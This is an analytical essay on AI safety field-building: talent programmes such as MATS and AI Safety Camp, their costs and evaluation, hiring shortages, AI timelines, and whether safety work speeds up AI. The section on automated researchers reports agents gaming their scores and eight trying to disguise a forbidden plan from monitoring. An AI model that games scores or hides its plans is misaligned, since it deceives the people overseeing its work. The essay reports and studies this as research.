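Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop a research agenda and found his first colleagues. His account is stronger evidence that MATS deserves credit for Apollo than a place on a list of alumni companies. But Hobbhahn also credits an earlier personal grant that removed his worries about money, the people in the San Francisco Bay Area who urged him to try, and the donors who funded Apollo's start. AI Safety Camp, an online programme that puts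 beginners into project teams, also lists two Apollo founders among its former participants, Holton and Yagudin report.

Each of these claims could be true. If Hobbhahn needed the grant, the fellowship and the start-up money to found Apollo, each has a counterfactual effect of one whole organisation, and adding the three effects together counts Apollo three times. The total can also be too low. If either of two student groups would have drawn a student into AI safety on its own, closing one of them would have changed nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though closing both would have lost the field a researcher.

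The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing credit. It gives each contributor the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributors could have arrived. Three programmes that were all necessary would get a third of the credit each, and two student groups that could each have done the job alone would get half each. The shares always add up to the whole. Someone still has to judge which contributions were necessary, and usually the only evidence is the memory of the person concerned. Kidd, in a comment on Holton and Yagudin's report, says that Shapley values are often hard to assign to training programmes, and recommends judging each programme by how well it does its own part.

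This kind of overlap is common. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 59 per cent of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, had also influenced their career plans. In the discussion under Holton and Yagudin's report, one researcher described going through AI Safety Camp, the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and two rounds of MATS before living on a research grant, so three programmes and a grantmaker could each count this person as a success.

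A funder should therefore not add up the careers its grantees claim. To decide whether to close one programme, it needs to know what would change if that programme closed and the others continued. To judge whether field-building as a whole is worth the money, it should count each person once and divide the total by the combined cost of everything that helped them.

### What a career change costs

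Holton and Yagudin produced one of the few published estimates of cost per new researcher. AI Safety Camp paid their firm, Arb Research, $10,000 for the assessment, and Arb's directors had themselves attended the camp, but readers can at least check the method. Holton and Yagudin followed 101 people from three online camps and found that 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp had done so afterwards, not counting their camp projects. They then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight, or 7.9 per cent of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

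Holton and Yagudin also surveyed all former participants. Twenty-four replied, about one in ten, and four said the camp had been pivotal in their move to alignment research. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate among all participants is 1.6 per cent. Holton and Yagudin estimated 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence. For a camp of 100 people costing between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, this gives $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, with central estimates of $12,000 to $30,000.

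These figures are low partly because of the assumptions behind them. There is no comparison group, so the eight people might have entered the field without the camp, and Holton and Yagudin say that it attracts people who are already interested. The figures also leave out displacement, and a displacement rate of one half would raise the central range to between $24,000 and $60,000. Even before displacement, the most cautious rate, 1.6 per cent, gives about $38,000 to $188,000 for the same budgets. The figures also depend on the assumptions that more AI safety research is good and that the camp does no harm.

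Whether $30,000 is cheap depends on who pays the new researcher's salary. Holton and Yagudin compare the cost of creating a researcher, which they put at about $40,000 for this purpose, with the $80,000 it takes to support an existing one for a year. If a university or company pays the salary, the funder gets a new researcher's career for about half the cost of supporting an existing researcher for a year. If the funder has to pay the salary too, training is only a small part of the total cost. Kidd called the comparison a false equivalence because established researchers have to train the new ones, and he thinks their time is scarcer than money.

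A rough calculation in the discussion under the report shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions. At $30,000 per researcher and ten years of work each, $1 million buys 333 years of research. A reader pointed out that the model used for comparison valued research engineers at a tenth of research scientists and discounted future work by 20 per cent a year. With that discount, and counting only the half of recruits assumed to become scientists, the figure fell to about 75 years. Allowing for a three-year delay before recruits start work would halve it again.

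### A study that would measure the effect

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) checked what 17 programmes publish about their results. None had published a comparison group of any kind. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, points out that programmes could build a comparison group from rejected applicants they have already scored, as MATS could with its waiting list.

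The proposed design is a regression discontinuity. It assumes that applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in later career outcomes at the cutoff must come mostly from the programme. The assumption is reasonable here because early judgements of talent are unreliable. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who reassessed 60 junior colleagues some time after first rating them. Of the two who had done best, the researcher had first rated one "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

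The study could work as follows:

1. Several programmes agree on a main outcome, such as full-time AI safety work eighteen months after the admission decision, and register it publicly before anyone sees the data.
2. They gather scores and decisions for past applicants, with consent or another proper legal basis. Where mentors choose for themselves, as at MATS, the analysts measure each applicant's distance from the cutoff in that mentor's ranking.
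3. People who do not know who was admitted look up each applicant's later jobs and publications, so the result does not depend on who answers a survey.
4. The analysts compare applicants on either side of the cutoffs, and record which rejected applicants joined another programme instead.
5. Employers who hire graduates say whom they would otherwise have chosen, and how much worse that person would have been.

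The fourth step matters because applicants MATS rejects may go to another fellowship. The comparison would then measure MATS against the next-best programme, and would understate what the programmes achieve together. Rejection may also discourage people who would have entered the field if they had never applied, which would make the programme look more effective than it is. Only the last step measures displacement. The only organisation Thomas-Walters found that had come close to doing this was 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

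Sample size is the main practical obstacle. Even a simple comparison would need about 350 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 30 to 40 per cent, and a regression discontinuity would need more. MATS and ARENA are far too small on their own, so only a pooled study over several rounds would be large enough.

Kidd objected to a stronger design, in which MATS would choose some fellows by lottery. He said that MATS relies on volunteer mentors who insist on picking their own fellows, and that the field may not have time to use a cohort for an experiment. These objections are partly convincing, but they do not apply to a study of past applicants, which would not affect who is admitted. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had made detailed internal studies of MATS and never published them. Publishing those would take even less work than studying past applicants.

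Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, raised a more serious problem: the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and they are never near the cutoff. When another reader made a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to find a role in AI safety without help. That is plausible for many of them, but Hobbhahn's account of Apollo is some evidence against it. A study at the cutoff could help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but measuring a programme's effect on its strongest participants would require a lottery that included them.

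## Which people does the field lack, and will AI do their work first?

A field with plenty of junior researchers and few people to manage them gains more from one manager than from another junior researcher, so a count of careers gained should not weight every recruit equally. Some AI safety employers have far too many applicants for one post and almost none for another. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship but, at the same time, heard from only a few qualified people when it was looking for someone to help run the fellowship.

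### How a post can attract hundreds of people and stay empty

In April 2026 two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, reported after conversations with about 30 senior leaders that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants. They said other vacancies may attract hundreds of applications, but often no more than five from people with the commitment to the mission, real knowledge of AI safety and general competence that employers want. This is an impression from hiring rounds at organisations they do not name.

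Combining such requirements leaves few candidates. Suppose 400 people apply for a job with three requirements, and one in five applicants meets each. If the requirements are unrelated, only one applicant in 125 meets all three, or about three people. 80,000 Hours adds that strong candidates tend to get several offers, so an employer can find three good people and hire none of them.

Employers disagree with outsiders about how much a manager needs to know about AI safety. Kairos and Constellation accept that newcomers can do finance or legal work, but want programme managers who already know the field. Someone who does similar work at a think tank replied that a good manager can learn a new subject well enough in two or three weeks. One of the post's authors answered that programme managers in small organisations make strategic decisions every week, and newcomers can take months to learn enough,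 if they ever do. Both were speaking from experience. If the think-tank manager is right, employers are causing much of the shortage by requiring knowledge that new hires could soon learn.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews with applicants, employers and recruiters, and offers some support for each side. One employer routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, which is hard to reconcile with "no more than five". But another found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. The number of qualified applicants therefore depends on whether an employer counts them before or after testing.

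Some posts also stay empty because employers would rather leave them open than risk a bad hire, which is understandable in an organisation of five people. But if AI risk is as urgent as these employers believe, going several months without a programme manager also does harm. Pay may be part of the problem too. 80,000 Hours says that the median technical job pays more than the median field-building job, so a capable generalist who could do either has a reason to choose research.

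### The evidence for each shortage

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring. She warns that most of them come from a few people and organisations, especially MATS, so several reports of the same shortage may share a single source.

**Junior researchers** are not scarce. Many fellowships admit fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to Zurek, although many also leave places unfilled.

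The shortage of **mentors** is the best documented. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. They described organisations that had money and promising junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. These organisations hire only people who can work almost alone, and they trust a reference from a researcher they know far more than an interview or a publication list. MATS has an interest in the finding about references, because its mentors supply them. Teichman also found that a few large organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

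**Managers** become more important as teams grow. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 MATS report, found that organisations with 10 to 30 staff prioritised strong communicators and managers alongside researchers. Zurek lists research managers among the hardest people to find, though a good one need not be an outstanding researcher. 80,000 Hours says that experienced staff sometimes have to manage, which takes them away from work they do better.

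**Senior operations staff** are also hard to find. Zurek writes that employers want people who are both experienced and committed to AI safety, but that most candidates are only one or the other. Her evidence includes five unpublished interviews she conducted. Recent vacancies at least confirm the demand. MATS's job advertisement *Recruiting Lead* sets a target of more than 40 full-time hires in a year, and Kairos (2026), which had three staff in January, has raised $50 million and is hiring for ten roles.

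**Policy specialists** seem to be in short supply, but Zurek found almost no current public data on them. Teichman's interviewees wanted people who had worked in government and knew how agencies and legislatures make decisions, which is hard to learn from reading. He interviewed fewer people about policy than about technical work. Some posts also require a security clearance, a home in Washington or Brussels, or a particular citizenship, which a fellowship can do little to change.

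**Founders are the group with the weakest evidence of a shortage.** Kairos and Constellation list them among the hardest people to find, but Zurek found no solid data and no incubator that had reported a lack of promising founders. Job vacancies do not show whether founders are scarce, because nobody advertises for a founder. A shortage of leaders can be equally hard to see if a researcher steps in out of duty when a director leaves.

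Zurek also reports a recent estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and some say they leave good opportunities unfunded because they lack time. The additional money expected from AI fortunes will worsen the shortage of grantmakers.

### Does the training favour researchers?

Kairos and Constellation estimate that fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 researchers in 2026, as well as about 300 people for other work. The estimate for researchers, which 80,000 Hours rounds to "around 2,000", covers 20 programmes, including part-time ones such as SPAR and the policy research fellowships at GovAI and IAPS. The other 300 people come from seven programmes for journalists, founders, communicators, student organisers and people going into government. Kairos and Constellation extrapolated partly from data that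 end in late 2024, and anyone who attends two programmes in a year may be counted twice.

Kairos and Constellation estimate that existing programmes lead to only 5 to 10 generalists a year getting jobs in field-building, when a single employer such as MATS wants dozens of new staff. This is better evidence that training favours researchers too much than the ratio of about seven to one. The ratio does not show this by itself, because Kairos and Constellation also say that the field employs a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, so its jobs are about as lopsided as its training.

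Most of the more than 2,000 fellows cannot go straight into a newly created AI safety job. If the whole field grew as fast as its technical staff, the roughly 1,100 jobs in the 2025 count would increase by about 230 a year. Even if the count missed half the field, there would be fewer than 500 new jobs a year. Departures create some vacancies too, and many fellows are students or already have jobs.

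In 2025 Christopher Clay argued that this system selects the wrong people for much of the work. He had completed a selective pre-university fellowship and then spent six months applying for others without success. He reasoned that most programmes admit only people who are excellent at research and want to make it their career. Organisations later choose managers and advocates from this group, so many of those managers and advocates are using their second-best skill. Someone at the 99th percentile in advocacy might fail to get a fellowship because they are only at the 94th in research. Clay made up these percentiles as an illustration, and rated his confidence in the argument as medium or low.

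Clay imagined two candidates for a senior management job. One had gone from MATS into research and then research management. The other had an MBA, had managed people at a technology company, and had discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay thought many employers would unfairly regard the MATS graduate as more committed. A commenter with long hiring experience would also have preferred the MATS graduate, but because he could teach a researcher to manage people and could not teach the other candidate enough about the technology to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and recalled teaching mathematics to non-technical people at a similar organisation, who all dropped out.

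These replies are convincing for research managers and for policy posts that depend on technical detail. They are much less so for press officers, event organisers or heads of operations, whose jobs Clay's argument also covers. Another reply suggested that few programmes train operations staff because a beginner's poor research usually wastes only a mentor's time, while poor operations work can seriously damage an organisation.

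New programmes have begun to address the gap. In summer 2026 Kairos and Constellation brought 27 generalists to Berkeley for the first Generator Residency, which lasts three months. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* reports that residents organise workshops, support student groups or act as chiefs of staff. The organisers hope that most residents who are looking for jobs will have one within a year, so the results will not be known before summer 2027.

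### People who prepare and find no post

Applying for jobs can take a lot of time. *New talent is coming to AI safety* mentions 670 applications for a single post, and a senior professional who went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. It also calculates that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, 1,996 of the 2,000 hours produce no job. Even if a language model quickly writes nine in ten of those applications, the other 50 take 200 hours, which is more than a month of full-time work.

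The personal toll can be much greater. Of the 18 experienced professionals interviewed, at least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and seven could no longer keep going. Most of the interviewees came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, which probably attracted frustrated applicants, so these seven cases are weak evidence of how common the experience is. Unpaid preparation also favours people with savings or a partner's income. Applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, so they cannot tell whether to improve a skill, try a different employer or stop.

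*A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* calls this an "employment marketplace failure" and does not blame the candidates. That seems right for experienced managers whose skills employers say they need, but it is less accurate for junior researchers. There are a few hundred new posts for some 2,000 fellows, so better matching would mostly change which fellows get one.

Technical skills are useful elsewhere in the AI industry, but knowledge of the AI safety field's organisations and arguments is much less useful outside it. 80,000 Hours warns that field-building offers relatively weak career prospects beyond AI safety. Generalists, whom employers say they need most, therefore take a larger risk than technical specialists when they prepare for a career in the field. Zurek suggests easy improvements, such as telling applicants when they nearly got in and letting them skip the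 first round at a similar programme.

### How AI progress changes the return on training

Training helps only if there is time to use it. Suppose a newcomer needs 18 months of courses, projects and fellowships before she can do useful AI safety work. She then has 102 useful months left if human work matters for another ten years, but only six if it matters for two.

| Human work matters for | Useful months after 18 months' preparation | Useful months after 3 months' preparation |
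|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 102 | 117 |
| 5 years | 42 | 57 |
| 2 years | 6 | 21 |

Training is harder to justify for someone who could already do useful work without it. Over ten years, 18 months of training is worthwhile if it makes her about 18 per cent more productive (120 ÷ 102 months). Over two years, it must make her four times as productive (24 ÷ 6). An eight-month hiring process would then use up the six months she had left after training. The field would also have little time to make up for the research her mentors gave up to teach her.

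This calculation gives every month equal weight. If the months just before very powerful AI arrives are the most important, six months of skilled work then could matter more than years of it now. AI tools may also let each person do more. But neither possibility helps someone who is still in training when the important decisions are made.

Kairos and Constellation argue that training is still worthwhile if less than three years remain, because motivated junior people learn quickly. The table supports this claim for a three-month programme but not for the full sequence from an online course through ARENA and SPAR to MATS. Short timelines also strengthen the case for mid-career recruits, who already know how to run a team or get a bill through a committee and may need only a few months to learn about AI safety.

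### What automated researchers have done

AI may take over some kinds of safety work many years before others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can find training methods that make a model behave better, which is a common kind of safety research. They chose ten failures that public tests can already measure, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with harmful requests.

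For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score and shared the result with the other agents. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the target model's general abilities. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

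Chen and colleagues then paid 28 human researchers to propose methods for the same tests. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison. The agents could test a method, see its score and try again, but the humans could not revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck makes it look somewhat better than it is. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better than these 28. A fairer comparison would give the humans the same computers and let them revise their ideas too.

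The difference in cost is harder to explain away. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the hardware on which it trained models, and a human researcher cost $150. At those rates, five agents could each work for 48 hours for a total of $960, less than the $1,200 for one person to work eight hours.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so the researcher's advice on where to start had no measurable benefit. The agents still relied on human research, because every run began with a review of the published literature. In a single trial on flattery, removing that review cut the score from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent of the possible improvement.

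The paper provides some of the best evidence that AI can now do part of a trainee's work. Two of its three authors work with Anthropic, which sells the model they tested. Chen was also a trainee in the Anthropic Fellows Program, one of the 20 research fellowships in the Kairos and Constellation estimate.

Employers expected this before the paper appeared. Teichman found that technical organisations mostly wanted to hire what MATS calls "Iterators", researchers who quickly run experiments on an established agenda. But these organisations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

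### What people may still need to do

Someone has to decide what the agents should work on. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. These agents have no score to improve when a failure is new or too rare to have a test. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expect their need for people who start new lines of research to grow within two years. Few newcomers can do that, and a fellowship that teaches them to carry out a mentor's plan may not prepare them for it.

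People also have to check the results. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that much empirical safety research resembles ordinary science, which humans have a good record of evaluating, but that some of it may be especially hard to judge. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to such work, where supervisors could miss an agent's mistakes. Even on tasks with clear scores, they found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, and the count excludes any cheating the monitoring missed.

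Checking takes experience, which makes it a poor first job. Teichman's interviewees said senior engineers recognise badly designed AI-written code and correct it, while junior engineers often accept it and produce work that someone must later rewrite. If employers stop hiring juniors for this reason, they will eventually run out of seniors. That would be a serious mistake if human work remains important for another ten years, but would make little difference if it remains important for only two.

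Managing and persuading people may remain human work for longer. 80,000 Hours says that social and entrepreneurial skills are hard to automate and will probably become more valuable as AI improves. Kairos and Constellation think it plausible that AI will take over safety research sooner than most other work. All three organisations promote field-building careers, and none cites a test comparable to the one Chen and colleagues ran on research. Their claim is less convincing for tasks such as drafting a briefing or screening applications, which AI can already do. But a legislator may still want advice from someone she has known for years, and an organisation still needs a person who is accountable for its decisions.

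## Does a larger safety field speed up AI development?

The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment found training methods that make a model less deceptive and less inclined to flatter. Those methods could also make the model easier to sell, and a developer that earns more can train a stronger one sooner. Safety work might hasten AI in four ways:

- People who trained for safety take jobs making AI more capable.
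- Concern about dangerous AI inspires people to found companies that build it.
- Safety methods make AI products more useful, and so more profitable.
- Visible safety work makes investors, customers and governments readier to go ahead.

All four are forms of capability spillover. Most of the events behind them are documented, but how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of them is unknown, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

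### Trainees who go into capability work

*MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that one of the 72 alumni who answered a 2024 survey, or 1.4 per cent, was working on AI capabilities. If ten of the roughly 85 who did not answer were also doing capability work, the share among all alumni would be 7 per cent.

A later count of MATS alumni found about 80 per cent working in safety and 10 per cent in capabilities, the same eight-to-one ratio that someone at MATS has quoted from its career data. The capabilities share may have risen from 1.4 per cent because the later count had better coverage, or because more alumni moved into capabilities work as the industry grew. MATS's 2025 alumni survey doesn't show which, because it records who works at a frontier developer but not whether they work on safety there. Even less is known about other programmes. When someone analysed more than 600 alumni profiles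 from nine fellowships, a reader replied that the biggest unanswered question was how many worked at frontier developers, and in which roles.

Defenders of MATS argue that it would help even if far more of its fellows went into capabilities research. Suppose there are 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capability to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. But the 500 extra capability researchers also speed up AI development, which leaves less time to prepare, and the ratio doesn't measure that.

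A rough estimate from another discussion assumes that 10 per cent more capability researchers would speed up progress by only about 3 per cent, because they crowd one another and progress also depends on computing power. On that basis, 500 more capability researchers would shorten a five-year path to powerful AI by about four weeks. At a ratio of eight safety researchers to one capability researcher, 500 new safety researchers would bring only about 60 capability researchers with them, which would shorten the path by three or four days. The effect would be smaller still because some of the 60 would have gone into capabilities anyway. That seems a good trade for a safety field 50 per cent larger.

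This calculation treats all capability researchers as equal, but a founder may matter far more than an employee. In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, an organisation that measures and forecasts AI progress, to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data from which AI systems can learn to do people's jobs, and aims to automate the whole economy as soon as possible. *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* (Dyos, 2025) reported the backlash to the company's announcement. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022, and most of Epoch's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about AI risk. Its money had therefore paid the salaries of people who went on to try to speed AI up.

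It is much less clear that this money caused Mechanize to exist. Epoch presumably gave the three founders expertise, a reputation and colleagues who shared their views. But the founders had openly doubted the standard arguments about AI risk for some time, and might have started a similar company from a university or a technology firm. Some observers denied that Epoch had ever been a safety organisation. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said he had grown more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more and supported faster AI development on balance, though his colleagues held a range of views.

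Mechanize does illustrate a risk in how the field recruits. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will soon transform the economy, but rejects the claim that it is likely to be catastrophic, has a reason to build it. One precaution is to prefer applicants who seem likely to go into safety, as ARENA does, but a funder that supported only people who agreed with it would also lose some who might spot its mistakes.

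Epoch's ordinary work can also help both legislators and AI developers. A legislator who wants to restrict the most capable models needs a way to measure capability, and a developer can use the same measurements to find where its model needs to improve.

### Companies founded in the name of safety

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of building safe AI and spreading its benefits widely. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains the funder's decision to give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy knew that OpenAI worked mostly on advancing the state of the art. It expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with another board member.

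Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed society within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that only worked on reducing risk. It thought a seat on OpenAI's board might help turn that influence towards caution. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which could also pay for capability research. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, also advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this when it announced the grant.

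The grant cannot have caused OpenAI's founding, which came two years earlier. It probably did little to speed up OpenAI's work either, since OpenAI had other large sources of money. A more serious charge is that concern about AI risk inspired the founding of OpenAI and then of Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei started with other former OpenAI staff in 2021. There is good evidence that the founders cared about risk. Open Philanthropy judged that OpenAI's leaders shared its values, including its concern about advanced AI. But it had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to be kept secure. OpenAI's founders were therefore not simply carrying out the safety field's plan.

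Some critics think that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as results of field-building, then field-building has done far more harm than good so far. They accept that safety-minded people did only a small part of capability research. But when few researchers took human-level AI seriously, safety-minded people made up a much larger share of those who did, and some helped start companies to build it. On this view, counting researchers leaves out the field's largest contribution to AI progress.

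One reply is that anyone who blames field-building for the AI companies must also credit it with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risk. That movement's long public record of warning about AI helps people take it seriously now that the systems are powerful. It is fair to count both effects, but this doesn't show that the benefits outweigh the harms.

Another reply is that the main advances had little to do with safety. In the discussion under a 2023 post by Christiano, a commenter pointed out that ordinary researchers working on language at Google invented the transformer, and that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on generative pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting text, had no connection with alignment. The transformer is a convincing example, but Radford's work is a weaker one because he did it at a company that concern about AI risk had helped to create. Without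 OpenAI, Google might have reached the same result soon afterwards, or might have left it undeveloped for years.

The past may also be a poor guide to what new recruits will do. In 2015, persuading a capable founder that human-level AI was possible could have changed the direction of the industry. Now nearly everyone in the industry has heard the idea, so one more believer makes much less difference. So someone can regret the founding of OpenAI and still support training more safety researchers today.

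Open Philanthropy was betting that safety-minded people inside a company can change its decisions. It rightly planned to ask each year whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. A public answer would help more than another argument about the founders' motives. One change that safety-minded staff made at OpenAI is well documented, and people still disagree about whether it was good.

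### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences to train a model. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model learns from those choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The first model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he wanted to make AI safer. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people cannot always judge the consequences of an action, and a model might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But most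 of the remedies that interested him also rely on expensive human judgement, and before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought even the basic method was impractical. He wanted to get it working so that others would start addressing its weaknesses.

Christiano's team then refined the method until it seemed ready for commercial use, and a group led by Ryan Lowe applied it to the models OpenAI sold. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also used RLHF. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months after launch.

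A critic replying to Christiano guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Although OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 had been public since 2020, the critic knew of no other capabilities-focused company that had built its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked.

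Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He thought it succeeded because anyone could use it and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. In his view, people would have found out anyway by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

The two came closer to agreeing once they compared numbers. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that. The critic added that each dollar of this money would bring powerful AI closer by three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of the money would go directly towards building such systems.

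| What happened | Estimated speed-up | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| A lasting 2–5% increase in AI investment | 1–2 weeks | Christiano |
| The same increase, with each dollar counting 3–5 times | 3–10 weeks | Christiano's figure multiplied by the critic's weighting |
| The release of ChatGPT, for whatever reason it succeeded | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |

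All of these estimates are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work. They range from days to a couple of months, a much narrower range than the tone of the argument suggests. The table omits the critic's view that there was a small chance ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

Two comparisons give some evidence of what RLHF itself contributed. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released two versions of a text model, the first trained to imitate answers that people had rated highly and the second trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest, though the versions may have differed in other ways too. In early 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, also known as Sydney, to its search engine Bing, and it became notorious for hostile replies. The critic cited an outsider's guess that its training had not included RLHF, and concluded that the next-best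 method could not produce a product anyone could sell. If the guess was right, RLHF did more to make models fit for public use than to make them more capable.

Another reader argued that Christiano's work on RLHF could not have been good. If other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by speeding up AI. The reply was that doing something earlier or differently also matters. If other researchers would have produced RLHF a year later, Christiano's work gave safety researchers an extra year to study its flaws and companies an extra year to profit from it. Neither defenders nor critics of RLHF can count one effect in full while dismissing the other as something that would have happened anyway.

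Christiano also doubts that withholding useful methods gains much time, because he thinks people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly when they realised their mistake. He expects most of the valuable safety work to happen when researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study, so a delay in 2018 would have helped little. One commenter objected that people could also use the extra time to decide not to rush. That is possible, but competitors would have to agree, and a few weeks' delay would not by itself make them do so.

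### Does visible safety encourage people to go ahead?

Bing's chatbot is also the clearest example of how safety can affect demand. A company will hesitate to let an AI system talk to its customers if the system threatens people. Work that prevents such threats allows wider use even if the model becomes no more capable. Critics have raised this point about safety research in general, and one response is that the effect is tiny compared with that of direct capabilities work.

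The effect probably varies by audience. Customers have an obvious reason to care about a chatbot's behaviour. But if the analyst Axios interviewed was right that investors don't worry about an AI apocalypse, research on preventing one can do little to reassure them. A government might permit a system because a respected laboratory had tested it, but it might have permitted the system without any test. This route has the weakest evidence of the four, because it depends on people's private reasons for going ahead.

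A related worry is that RLHF hides problems, because a model that has learned to give answers people like may look safe without being safe. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study the underlying problems, and that without it companies would hide the same problems with cruder fixes. He compares slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public opposes new ones. The comparison fits a chatbot that is merely annoying, but it works less well if the annoying behaviour is an early sign of something dangerous.

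### How companies and governments adjust

An argument from 2026 takes this worry further. Its author thinks that safety work must be judged by how companies, governments and the public respond to it, much as the formula for careers gained subtracts the people who would have entered the field anyway. The first part concerns companies' budgets:

1. A company pays for some safety work because it protects the brand and helps to avoid lawsuits and regulation.
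2. It keeps spending until another dollar on safety would bring it no more commercial benefit than another dollar on capabilities.
3. A charity then pays outside researchers to do some of the same work.
4. The company can now buy less of it, so the total hardly changes, and the company spends most of the saving on capabilities.

Suppose a company wants $100 million worth of safety work and outsiders provide $20 million of it free. If the company cuts its own budget to $80 million, the total amount of safety work stays the same and the company has $20 million left over. If it cuts its budget by only $5 million, the total rises by $15 million. The size of the cut depends on how closely the outsiders' work matches what the company would have bought, and on whether the company notices. Comparing companies' internal budgets before and after an outside group released a useful tool would show how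 large the cut usually is.

The same reasoning applies to employees. Someone who trains a company's models to refuse harmful requests may be doing a job the company would have filled anyway. But the author accepts that a person who cares about catastrophic risk may do it better. A company might be satisfied with a model that passes its tests, while such a person would also ask whether the model had learned to deceive the testers. This is the strongest reason to think safety staff inside companies make a difference, and it applies most to those with authority to delay a release.

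The second part of the argument, about warnings, could apply even to work that nobody else would have done. When AI systems visibly misbehave, people become more aware of the risk, companies spend more on safety, and governments may pass rules. Visible failures then become rarer, people worry less, and the effort falls again. The author compares this to a thermostat. A safety method that prevents small failures may therefore reduce the effort that others make later. But this process responds only to visible failures, and a model that hides its aims may cause none until it is too late.

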